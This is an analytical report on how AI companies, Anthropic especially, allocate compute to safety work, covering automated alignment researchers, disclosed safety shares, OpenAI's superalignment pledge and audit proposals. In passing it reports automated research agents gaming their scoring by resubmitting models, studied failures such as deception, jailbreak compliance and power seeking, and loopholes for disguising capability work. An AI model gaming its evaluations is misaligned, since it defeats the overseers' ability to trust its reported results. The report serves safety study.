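Testing checkpoints saved during training can show when a behaviour first appeared, which narrows the search for its cause. Most of the compute goes to inference, but early checkpoints often need further training too. A base model only continues text, so researchers may have to train each checkpoint to act as an assistant before they can test it like the final product. The first stage of Tice and colleagues' post-training used about 4 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the number used in pretraining. Repeating that stage for 20 checkpoints would add about 15% to the training compute.

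If a behaviour appears between two checkpoints, researchers can retrain from the earlier one with one thing changed, which takes much less compute than starting over. Outsiders can do this only if the developer shares the checkpoints, as *Deep Ignorance* did with versions saved after 500 billion tokens.

Without this kind of experiment, a company may have to guess why its models' behaviour changed. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of the behaviour. What it calls biased reasoning had become less common in newer production models, and it suspects, with some evidence, that updated training environments are responsible. But successive production models differ in many ways, so retraining one model with only the environments changed would be a much stronger test. That model might have to be large, because a small one might not be able to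 attempt the tasks in which the behaviour appeared.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents can now do some of this training research. In March 2026 Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an agent that fine-tunes models to fix safety failures with little human help. Anthropic published a larger experiment in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters:

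- deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), hallucination and concealing uncertainty;
- complying with jailbreaks, and following instructions hidden in the material a model processes;
- power seeking, and exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants;
- social bias and privacy violations.

Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 (a successor to the H100) and used the score to plan its next attempt. A team had up to 48 hours per failure. The score measured how far the method moved the model from its untrained result (0%) to a perfect one (100%). The best methods scored between 26% and 96%, according to Anthropic, and all ten also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

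Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but their tests were too small to confidently detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. The models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and none of these drops led to a rejection. A stricter check would need more test questions for every method.

The whole search was cheap. Running ten teams of five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $9,600, at about $4 per agent per hour for model use. Training all 1,601 proposed methods for half an hour each would take about 800 chip-hours, or $1,600 at the H100 price, and testing them could cost about the same.

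For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and earned $150 an hour. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't test their ideas and improve them, while each team of agents tried about 150 methods. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. For three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. A single trial run might have helped the researchers fix this. Chen and colleagues say they don't consider this a direct comparison.

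Anthropic reports in its summary that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while humans closed 20%. The human figure averages six researchers' proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early checkpoint of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap, while the released model closed 72%. The winning dataset had about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That figure appears to leave out the data used in failed attempts. The checkpoint had also already received some alignment training, and the production procedure has to cover more than these ten failures.

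Anthropic had published the total cost of a smaller experiment in April, in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. In 800 agent-hours, the agents recovered 97% of the performance lost by training without correct answers. Two of the researchers had recovered 23% in seven days by tuning existing methods.

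| Experiment | Model trained | Search | Published compute or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 4 billion parameters | Nine agents, 800 agent-hours | About $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour |
| Chen and colleagues, one failure at a time | 2 to 7 billion | Five agents per failure, up to 48 hours | $4 per agent-hour for model use; 30 minutes on one H200 per method |
| Chen and colleagues, ten failures at once | 32 billion and 72 billion | Twelve agents per model, seven days | Eight H100s per agent |
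| Chen and colleagues, Opus 4.8 | Not public | More than 50 attempts, about 60 hours | None |

The $22 rate includes chips for training, while the $4 rate doesn't. In the third experiment, the agents' chip time comes to about 16,100 H100-hours per model, or $32,000, not counting scoring. The agents submitted 341 versions of the smaller model, and testing 340 of them took about 186,000 conversations.

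### From people to compute

These prices show how automation shifts the limit on safety research from people to chips. Eight H100s cost $16 an hour at the usual price. That is about a tenth of the combined cost when a researcher paid $150 an hour uses them, but four fifths when the user is an agent that costs $4 an hour. A company can also start a hundred more agents in an afternoon, much faster than it could hire as many experienced researchers, but each agent needs chips to test its ideas.

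The agents may not need people to supply the ideas either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea, and these did no better than 30 runs without one. But Wen and colleagues got faster progress by giving each agent a different broad direction, so some guidance may still help.

The compute needed depends on how long it takes to see whether a method works. Testing 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours, about $150. Running the 3,000-run test described earlier on all 150, at $213,000 per method, would cost $32 million. Chen and colleagues expect this problem with failures that appear only during days of agentic work. They suggest training models to predict which methods will succeed, so that agents run only the most promising experiments.

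People still have to decide what the agents should measure, and Wen and colleagues expect this to become the main bottleneck. When agents optimised for one test of hidden instructions, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that test but did worse than the untrained model on a second test and barely better on a third. A monitor also found agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model, hoping to score higher by chance.

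Scoring can catch some mistakes, but much alignment research has no clear measure of success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents doing this research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. If so, more chips would produce more research without making it more trustworthy.

### Whether small models are enough

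One view is that good safety research needs little compute because it can use small models. For the same number of training tokens, trying 150 methods on a 2-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as trying three on a 100-billion-parameter model. Small models are also the only practical choice for most data-removal experiments. Chen and colleagues' methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used, though frontier models are much larger still.

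In a much larger test, Wen and colleagues applied one of their best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect that they hadn't drawn out the model's judgements well enough, so the method may not be at fault. They also warn that a good idea can fail when tested on small models. Approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models, but might work on more capable ones.

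Some failures can't appear in a small model, because a model has to be fairly capable before it can recognise a test, plan a deception or break out of a sandbox. Chen and colleagues left out benchmarks on which a small model scored near zero, because the model might lack the ability being tested. This makes the measurements more reliable but limits the research to failures that small models can show. Even tests on the full-size model can miss serious problems. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that seen in its incidents.

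Small models are therefore useful for inventing methods and comparing possible causes, but they provide only weak evidence about whether a frontier model is safe. To limit the number of expensive runs, a safety team can search on small models and repeat only the best few results at full size. It will still need frontier-scale compute for those repeat runs, for fine-tuning to find out what a new model can do, and for studying failures that appear only in long agentic work.

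## How much compute goes to safety and how much to capability

Even a safety team that works mostly on small models needs some frontier-scale compute, and how much it gets depends on how the company divides its chips. In the most direct measurement published, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work. Infobae describes this work as projects such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations.

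This is a low estimate, because Anthropic counts a project as capability work if it serves safety and capability equally. If such projects used another 4% of research compute, counting half of that as safety work would raise safety's share to 8%, and counting all of it would raise the share to 10%.

It is less clear whether the 6% includes the monitoring of Anthropic's own agents. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the compute as going to "safety monitoring", which doesn't match the projects Infobae lists. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference it covers. If agents' inference made up half of Anthropic's research compute and monitoring added 20% to that inference, monitoring alone would take about 9% of the new total, more than the whole safety share. So either Anthropic's monitoring uses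 less compute than that, or it covers less inference, or the 6% excludes it.

### What the 12% measures

Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, and press accounts of it conflict. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, safety's share of compute rose to 12% for research that AI carried out. Business Today and Infobae describe the figure the same way, and Ghaffary's range of 6% to 12%, depending on the type of research, is consistent with this. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used 12% of Anthropic's research compute, which would make the figure a measure of automation rather than safety.

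The first reading is more likely, since only EconoTimes gives the other account, and it published more than a month after the others. But its account is also plausible, because Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, and work of that kind could well have used 12% of the compute.

If the first reading is right, the two figures limit how much of the research compute AI-led work can have used. Let a be that share, and h the safety share of all other research compute. Then:

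6% = 12% × a + h × (1 − a)

AI-led work's share of the compute, a, can't be more than about half, because h, the share of the remaining compute that goes to safety, can't be negative. If AI-led work used a quarter of the compute, h would be 4%, and AI-led work would put three times that share into safety. One possible reason for the difference is that people still direct the largest training runs, which are mostly capability work.

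### What one week cannot show

A company's use of compute can change a lot from week to week. Suppose a company spends ten weeks on a large training run and the next ten on smaller experiments. If safety gets 4% of research compute during the run and 8% afterwards, the average is 6%, though the share isn't 6% in any single week. The weeks just before a release may also include unusually many safety tests. We can't tell from the 6% average which kind of week mid-July was.

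Anthropic will publish these measures regularly, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, which would show whether the July week was typical. Regular publication would also remove the concern that a company could look at the data and then pick a flattering week, though there is no sign that Anthropic did this. Anthropic plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor the figures too, but for the first one readers have to rely on the company's own sorting of its projects. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if AI companies agree to slow down together.

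A share doesn't show whether safety work is growing, either. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). It spent about $5 billion of that in the second half of the year, then $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If research compute grew at the same rate as this spending, a safety team needed almost 80% more compute in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months just to keep its share. A team that started at 6% and kept the same amount of compute would have dropped to about 3.4%.

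### Turning the share into dollars

Converting the 6% into an amount of money requires knowing how much Anthropic spends on research compute. The best source is its S-1, the registration statement for its stock-market listing. Anthropic filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

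The economist Li Gan also uses the filing in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which claims that at least 73% of one frontier company's compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers. The 73% is what remains after subtracting Anthropic's $2.38 billion cost of serving those customers, but it isn't all research. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took up to $640 million of the remainder. This leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and internal use. Some of the internal use may be ordinary office work.

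In Gan's model, once capability research uses more than 64% of a company's compute, the company loses less by taking extra safety compute from that research than from customers. Gan uses the 73% figure, which puts Anthropic above this threshold. If the 66% figure is closer to the truth and 6% of that is safety work, capability research takes about 62%, just below the threshold. Since 66% is a minimum, the filing can't show which side Anthropic is on.

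The measured week fell in the third quarter, for which the S-1 gives no results, but earlier quarters allow a rough estimate of the compute bill. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion from April to June, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), and Tom's Hardware reports that it took in $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute in that quarter. Its compute bill was therefore about $5.6 billion, up 65% from about $3.4 billion in the first quarter. Another 65% rise would bring the third-quarter bill to about $9.2 billion.

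Total costs suggest a lower figure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, so adjusted costs were about $15 billion. Compute was about 53% of operating costs in the first half of the year, and the same share of $15 billion would be $7.9 billion. This is probably too low, because companies usually leave some non-compute costs, such as shares given to staff, out of adjusted figures. A round $10 billion is a reasonable upper estimate.

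| Period | Compute bill | Share assumed to be research | Safety compute at 6% of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | 66% | $356 million |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | 73% | $392 million |
| Second quarter | $5.6 billion | 73% | $245 million |
| Third quarter, lower estimate | $7.9 billion | 73% | $346 million |
| Third quarter, upper estimate | $10 billion | 73% | $438 million |

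The upper estimate of about $440 million a quarter, or $34 million a week, assumes that the July week was typical and that all compute not used to serve paying customers went to research. The first assumption affects the estimate more. If the average safety share were 4%, the quarterly amount would be about $290 million, and at 10% it would be $730 million. Lowering the research share from 73% to 66% reduces the estimate only from $438 million to $396 million.

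These amounts leave out the cost of safeguards on customer traffic. Anthropic says its newest classifiers add roughly 1% overhead, and 1% of the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 is about $24 million. Including that $24 million would change the first-half estimate by less than a tenth.

Much larger sums may follow. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, although Anthropic can cancel some of it. If 66% of that went to research and 6% of the research compute went to safety, safety work would get about $4 billion a year. Safety teams might not be able to use that much well. The automated search for fixes to ten alignment failures, described in the last section, cost only about $13,000 in model use and chips.

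### The same spending against other totals

How big 6% looks also depends on the total it is measured against. Final training runs use much less compute than research as a whole. In an Epoch AI newsletter, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used Epoch AI's earlier estimate.

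They estimated the FLOP needed to train each released model and converted the result to dollars:

cost = FLOP / (chip's top speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, training the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from the first section would cost about $2.7 million. That is eight times the earlier figure of $340,000, which assumed full speed and 8-bit numbers. Lower utilisation accounts for a factor of four, and the remaining factor of two comes from using the chips' speed with 16-bit numbers, as Denain and Wu did for almost every model.

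| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models the companies never released and other research. Companies pay for a model some months before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

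The shares are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes the research on them. The newsletter also gives two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Using the lower range would raise the estimated cost of that part of training. Even so, final runs would have to cost several times the OpenAI estimate to make up most of the $5 billion.

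None of these figures is for Anthropic or for 2026. If Anthropic's final runs took the same share of research compute as OpenAI's did in 2024, its safety work used over 60% as much as the final training of all the models it released. The lower estimate for the first half of 2026, $356 million, looks very different against each total:

| Total | Safety compute as a share of it |
|---|---|
| Final training runs, if they took 9.6% of research compute | 62% |
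| Research compute | 6% |
| All compute and infrastructure | 4% |
| All operating costs | 2.1% |

A company could truthfully quote any of these numbers, so a safety share means little unless the company also gives the total it used.

Safety's share of compute can also depend on whether it is measured in spending, chip-hours or FLOP. Denain and Wu measured spending. They note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because researchers wait between jobs, fix errors and restart failed work. If safety work consists mostly of experiments, its share of FLOP could be lower than its share of chip-hours. The Infobae and KSL accounts don't give the unit for Anthropic's 6%.

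Some published splits are only assumptions used for illustration. Gan's model assumes that 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, which would put safety at about 9% of research compute. An example disclosure by Dean and Larsen has 64% for capability research and 4% for other research. That ratio is close to Anthropic's, but because it is illustrative, it isn't independent support for the 6%.

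### Compared with outside budgets

Even the lower estimate is large compared with the budgets of outside evaluators. By that estimate, Anthropic spent $356 million on safety compute in six months, about five times the $71 million that METR raised over a similar period, and METR also has to pay its staff from that money. In 2023 the British government started the taskforce that became UK AISI with an initial £100 million, which also had to cover more than compute.

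Anthropic's estimated safety compute is almost $2 million a day, while the Hugging Face investigation used about $67,000 of credits a day. The real gap in compute is wider, because the credits are valued at list price and Anthropic's figure is its own cost. Outside evaluators could repeat only a small part of a company's safety work, so it matters a great deal which part they choose.

More money would let evaluators rent more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Evaluators could use rented chips for interpretability on open models or for experiments on training data, but not to test unreleased models.

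### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. According to Gan, the company pledged to give this work, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

The phrase "to date" made the promise much smaller than it sounded, because 20% of a fixed amount becomes a smaller share as the total grows. If a company's compute triples every year, as Anthropic's spending did from 2024 to 2025, 20% of the starting amount is 6.7% of the total after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. The pledge could also mean either that the team would have a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 chips throughout the four years, or that its compute over the four years would add up to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured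 by 2023.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded their team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20%. That summer Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company.

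Altman's version doesn't answer the complaint, because it changes who receives the compute. Safety efforts across a company can include tests before a release and monitoring of live traffic, which do little for research on controlling future systems. Epoch AI estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference. If monitoring added 20% to all of that inference, it would use about 9% of the new total and meet almost half of the commitment without any alignment research. (OpenAI's 20% estimate for monitoring is a separate figure that happens to match the pledge.)

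The reports against OpenAI rely on a departing leader and anonymous sources, but they are consistent with each other. Altman didn't say in his statement how much compute the team had received, so outsiders can't work out how far short OpenAI fell. A fifth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 would have been $1 billion, about twice Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI spent on its final training runs. The original pledge was probably worth much less, since it covered only compute secured by July 2023.

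### What other companies disclose

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to publish a share comparable to Anthropic's. OpenAI's estimate of its monitoring overhead covers only one kind of safety work. Business Today reports that Anthropic would like other companies to publish similar measurements but acknowledges that no standard method exists. Without one, two companies could classify the same project differently, and the one with the looser definition of safety work would look safer.

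Stock-market listings may provide more of the totals. Denain and Wu hope to learn more when OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, publish their accounts. According to Hindustan Times, though, OpenAI has put off its listing until next year. Google and Meta already publish accounts, but their AI labs are parts of much larger businesses. Anthropic's filing doesn't give a safety share, and the 6% figure comes from a separate post.

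The number of chips a company has is a poor guide to how much compute it uses for its own research. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) has agreed to supply Anthropic with Nvidia computing capacity worth up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. An outsider who counted all of SpaceXAI's chips as its own research compute would include capacity that Anthropic uses.

### Why counting papers misleads

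Publications are easier to count than chip-hours. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capability or something else, then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve over time for each company.

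OpenAI's safety share rose, Google DeepMind's rose slightly and Anthropic's fell steadily. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation for safety came mostly from its work around 2023. But the confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, and Finke warned that the count might have little to do with how much safety research the companies do.

The problems are serious enough that the trends are weak evidence about compute. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which Finke hadn't included. Another explained that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which lowers the safety share of its publications without showing that it neglects safety. That reader also noted that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable.

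That last habit can greatly distort the result. Suppose a company runs 100 projects of equal size, 20 on safety and 80 on capability, and publishes 80% of the safety work and 10% of the rest. Sixteen of its 24 papers, or 67%, are about safety. If the company keeps the same mix of research but starts publishing 30% of its capability work, perhaps to advertise a new product, it has 40 papers and the safety share drops to 40%. Finke accepted that something like this might explain Anthropic's decline.

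Projects also differ in how much compute they use. Training a hidden behaviour into a test model can cost about $12 in chip time, while a pretraining experiment on a fairly small model costs $40,000 per run, yet each can produce one paper. Finke suggested using preprints and weighting them by the number of authors. This would better measure people's effort but not compute, because a small team can run a very large experiment.

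### The cost of delay

Safety measures can also delay a company's training, and the share of compute used for safety doesn't reflect that delay. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August 2026, in addition to its two-week pause in other reinforcement learning. Anthropic paused training in its higher-risk environments for several weeks.

A pause in capability work can make safety's share of research compute misleading. Suppose a company gives 6% of its research compute to safety and then stops a quarter of its capability work. If it uses the idle chips to serve customers, safety's share rises to 7.8% with no increase in safety work. If it leaves the chips idle and still counts them as research compute, the share stays at 6%.

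The cost of a pause depends partly on whether the chips can be used for something else. Anthropic's customers want more compute than it can supply, so it could earn money from the chips that a pause frees. But Gan reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that leased infrastructure may not suit its needs if they change. Chips that a company set up for a large training run might therefore stand idle for part of the pause.

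Delaying a model's release may cost a company more than its safety compute does. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise that by 5%, releasing it two weeks late would cost about $130 million in sales. That is almost twice the upper estimate for Anthropic's safety compute over the same two weeks, which is $34 million a week. The 5% is a made-up figure for illustration, and some customers might buy later instead.

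Delay also gives safety teams more time before the next model is released. If a company extends development from 12 months to 15 and keeps its compute capacity and the safety share constant, its safety team gets 25% more compute before the release. In Gan's model, delay lets safety knowledge build up for longer before each new level of capability, but it also exposes people for longer to the risks of existing AI models.

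Companies still have strong commercial reasons to avoid delays. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and makes any broader slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. Anthropic's pause in its training environments is some evidence that it will accept a delay on its own, but the pause covered only part of its training and lasted weeks.

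## Proposals to reserve compute for safety

Safety work was measured at about 6% of Anthropic's research compute, far below the levels in several proposals. The proposals' percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because they measure different things.

In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan. Budgets cover staff as well as compute, so a third of the budget may not include a third of the compute. For example, a company that spends $70 million on research compute and $30 million on research staff could reach a third by giving safety half its staff and $18.3 million of compute, or 26% of its research compute. The compute share could be much lower if more of the staff worked on safety.

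The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes that the US government require companies to use at least about 25% of their total compute for safety research and 70% to serve outside customers, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The organisation, which forecasts AI progress, is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile from roughly the "Automated Coder" stage, when companies would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI. Its staff's median forecasts for that stage range from 2027 to 2030.

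In November, Dean and Larsen proposed on the same organisation's blog to limit capability research instead. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by AI doing AI research, by a year. In their illustration of such a shift, capability work, including customer traffic that the company later trains on, falls from 66% of compute to 20%. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to serving customers, 7 to safeguard classifiers and 7 to research with little benefit to capability.

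| Proposal | Requirement | Measured against | Safety's share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third for safety and ethical use | Research budget | Depends on spending on staff |
| AI Futures Project | At least 25% for safety and 70% for customers | All compute | At least 83% |
| Dean and Larsen | At most 15% for capability work | All compute | No minimum; 37% in their illustration |

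All of these percentages are illustrative, not measured. The AI Futures Project offers its minimums as examples, and Dean and Larsen made up their splits to show what a company might disclose. They also say they aren't very confident in any detail of the plan.

### From job logs to a published share

Dean and Larsen's procedure starts with a log of every job on the company's chips, which records the chip type and the hours used. For a research job, the log also records the owner, the code and the data, with links to the AI agent that started the job and to any further jobs it launched. For customer use, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the text will be used for training.

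The links are needed because agents now do much of the research. An agent's conversation may look like ordinary office use, but if the agent launched a thousand experiments on a new training method, its tokens count as capability research. The log is also incomplete because some customers have contracts under which the company keeps none of their text, so an auditor can see how many tokens they used but not what for.

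The company then converts the hours on different chips to one unit, such as H100-equivalents. Suppose it used 100,000 H100-hours for capability research and 100,000 hours on Amazon's Trainium2 for safety. In raw hours, safety gets half. Based on the chips' on-paper speeds, a Trainium2-hour counts as about 0.66 of an H100-hour, which lowers safety's share to 40%. A conversion based on memory could give a different share, so Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use.

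Next, AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work, and the company estimates how much compute was idle. It publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that it classed as non-capability work, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

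A sample of 30 would include no mislabelled capability projects about 4% of the time if they made up 10% of the compute in that category, and about 55% of the time if they made up 2%. Even when the sample includes one, readers have to recognise it from the company's own description.

An outside auditor would then verify the disclosure. Embedded evaluators could do this, since they already have access to internal systems. Dean and Larsen also want companies to face penalties for false reports. They suggest that companies publish the figures at first in the safety framework required by SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later in financial disclosures.

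### Ways around the audit

Outsiders can check how much compute a company uses more easily than what the company uses it for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what inspectors could verify now or soon. But safety experiments can be hard to tell apart from capability experiments, because both may run nearly the same code on the same chips.

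Dean and Larsen argue that their basic procedure couldn't reliably verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure to slow down would look for loopholes. Two of the loopholes that worry them most, misclassifying capability work and using outside compute, can occur without deliberate deception. For example, a team that wants its experiment approved may sincerely describe it as safety research.

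In the AI Futures Project's example of the outside-compute problem, a company has another firm generate training data, or run a model through practice tasks, and then buys the graded results. The company's own log would show little or no capability research. If the other firm used the company's model, the company would log the work as serving a customer. To close this loophole, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

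A strict definition of capability work closes some loopholes but could discourage some safety work. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that accounting rules should be hard to game but shouldn't discourage companies from reducing risk. Dean and Larsen count any job that helps capability at all, which makes it harder to disguise capability research as safety work. Under a 15% cap, however, a safety project with a small capability benefit would compete with ordinary training runs for the same limited compute, and the company might drop the project.

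Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. This is their estimate, not the result of a trial audit. If the 6% means six points of total compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21% for capability work, which would still be a large cut from 66%. But six points is more than the 4% that their example company gives to non-capability research before the shift. An audit with that error could therefore confirm a deep cut in capability compute, but it would be a poor check on a small safety quota.

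### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

To try to avoid the classification problem, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the work they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published everything. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

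Publication could make the research less useful. A company may not want to use its production code or best algorithms in experiments that rivals will read about, and results from older methods may not apply to its newest models. The AI Futures Project would therefore exempt some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to approve other redactions but would have to publish any capability gains.

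The minimum would start at around 5% of all compute, low enough that little harm would follow if companies effectively spent it all on capability. Regulators would adjust the rules until the work seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress, and then raise the minimum to about 25%. The 6% of research compute that Anthropic spends on safety is roughly 4% of all its compute, so under a 5% minimum it would have to do only slightly more safety work than it does now, and the main change would be how much of that work it has to publish.

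### Who should give up the compute

Companies can take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two options in a model of a single AI company, where x, s and i are the shares of compute for capability research, safety research and customers:

x + s + i = 1

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder stage to 1 for an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It rises at the rate

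dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the company's total compute, and φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability F. The elasticity ε describes how strongly the pace responds to research compute.

Gan assumes that a company starts with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, with an elasticity of 1/2. If the company halves its research share, its pace is multiplied by √(1/2), or about 0.71, a loss of 29%.

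At full speed, Gan's company takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1. At 71% of that pace it would take 25.5 months, but Gan also assumes that total compute doubles every six months. The slower company therefore has more chips when it reaches the later stages, and it finishes after 22.1 months, 4.1 months later than at full speed.

The same calculation for a cut from 66% to 15% gives a delay of about nine months, not far from Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year. But the two estimates aren't independent, because Gan took the 18 months from an AI Futures Project example.

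Safety research produces knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company also learns from studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about 21%.

Taking compute from capability research also slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. Customers lose out whether the compute comes from that research or from the chips that serve them. Using the chips that serve them reduces the service they get now, while taking compute from research delays both better models and the end of that research, when its chips become free for other uses.

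Gan compares the two sources of compute for a company that has already raised safety's share to 14.8% by taking compute from customers. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute to safety. Hazard measures accumulated risk, and service is an index.

| Source of the extra point | Reduction in hazard | Service lost | Reduction per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
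| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all its chips | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use none of them | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

The cheaper way to reduce risk therefore depends on how much compute customers could use once capability research ends. If they could use more than 63.5% of the company's total, it is cheaper to take compute from customers, and if less, from capability research.

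Gan's catastrophe probabilities are assumptions, not forecasts. In the main case, raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 14.8% by taking compute from customers lowers the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 58%. The AI Futures Project gave the 75% only as an example, along with a 40% chance under stricter safety rules. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Starting from 25% instead of 75% lowers all the risk estimates but leaves the break-even point at 63.5%, so the choice of where to take the compute from doesn't depend on accepting the 75%.

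### What changes the answer

Other assumptions matter much more. The middle column of the table below gives Gan's baseline, and the outer columns give values at which one source is cheaper whether or not customers can use the freed chips.

| Assumption | Customers should pay | Baseline | Capability research should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research's share of compute | Below 42% | 50% | Above 64% |
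| Elasticity of research pace | Above 0.85 | 0.5 | Below 0.31 |
| Exponent for the value of service | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

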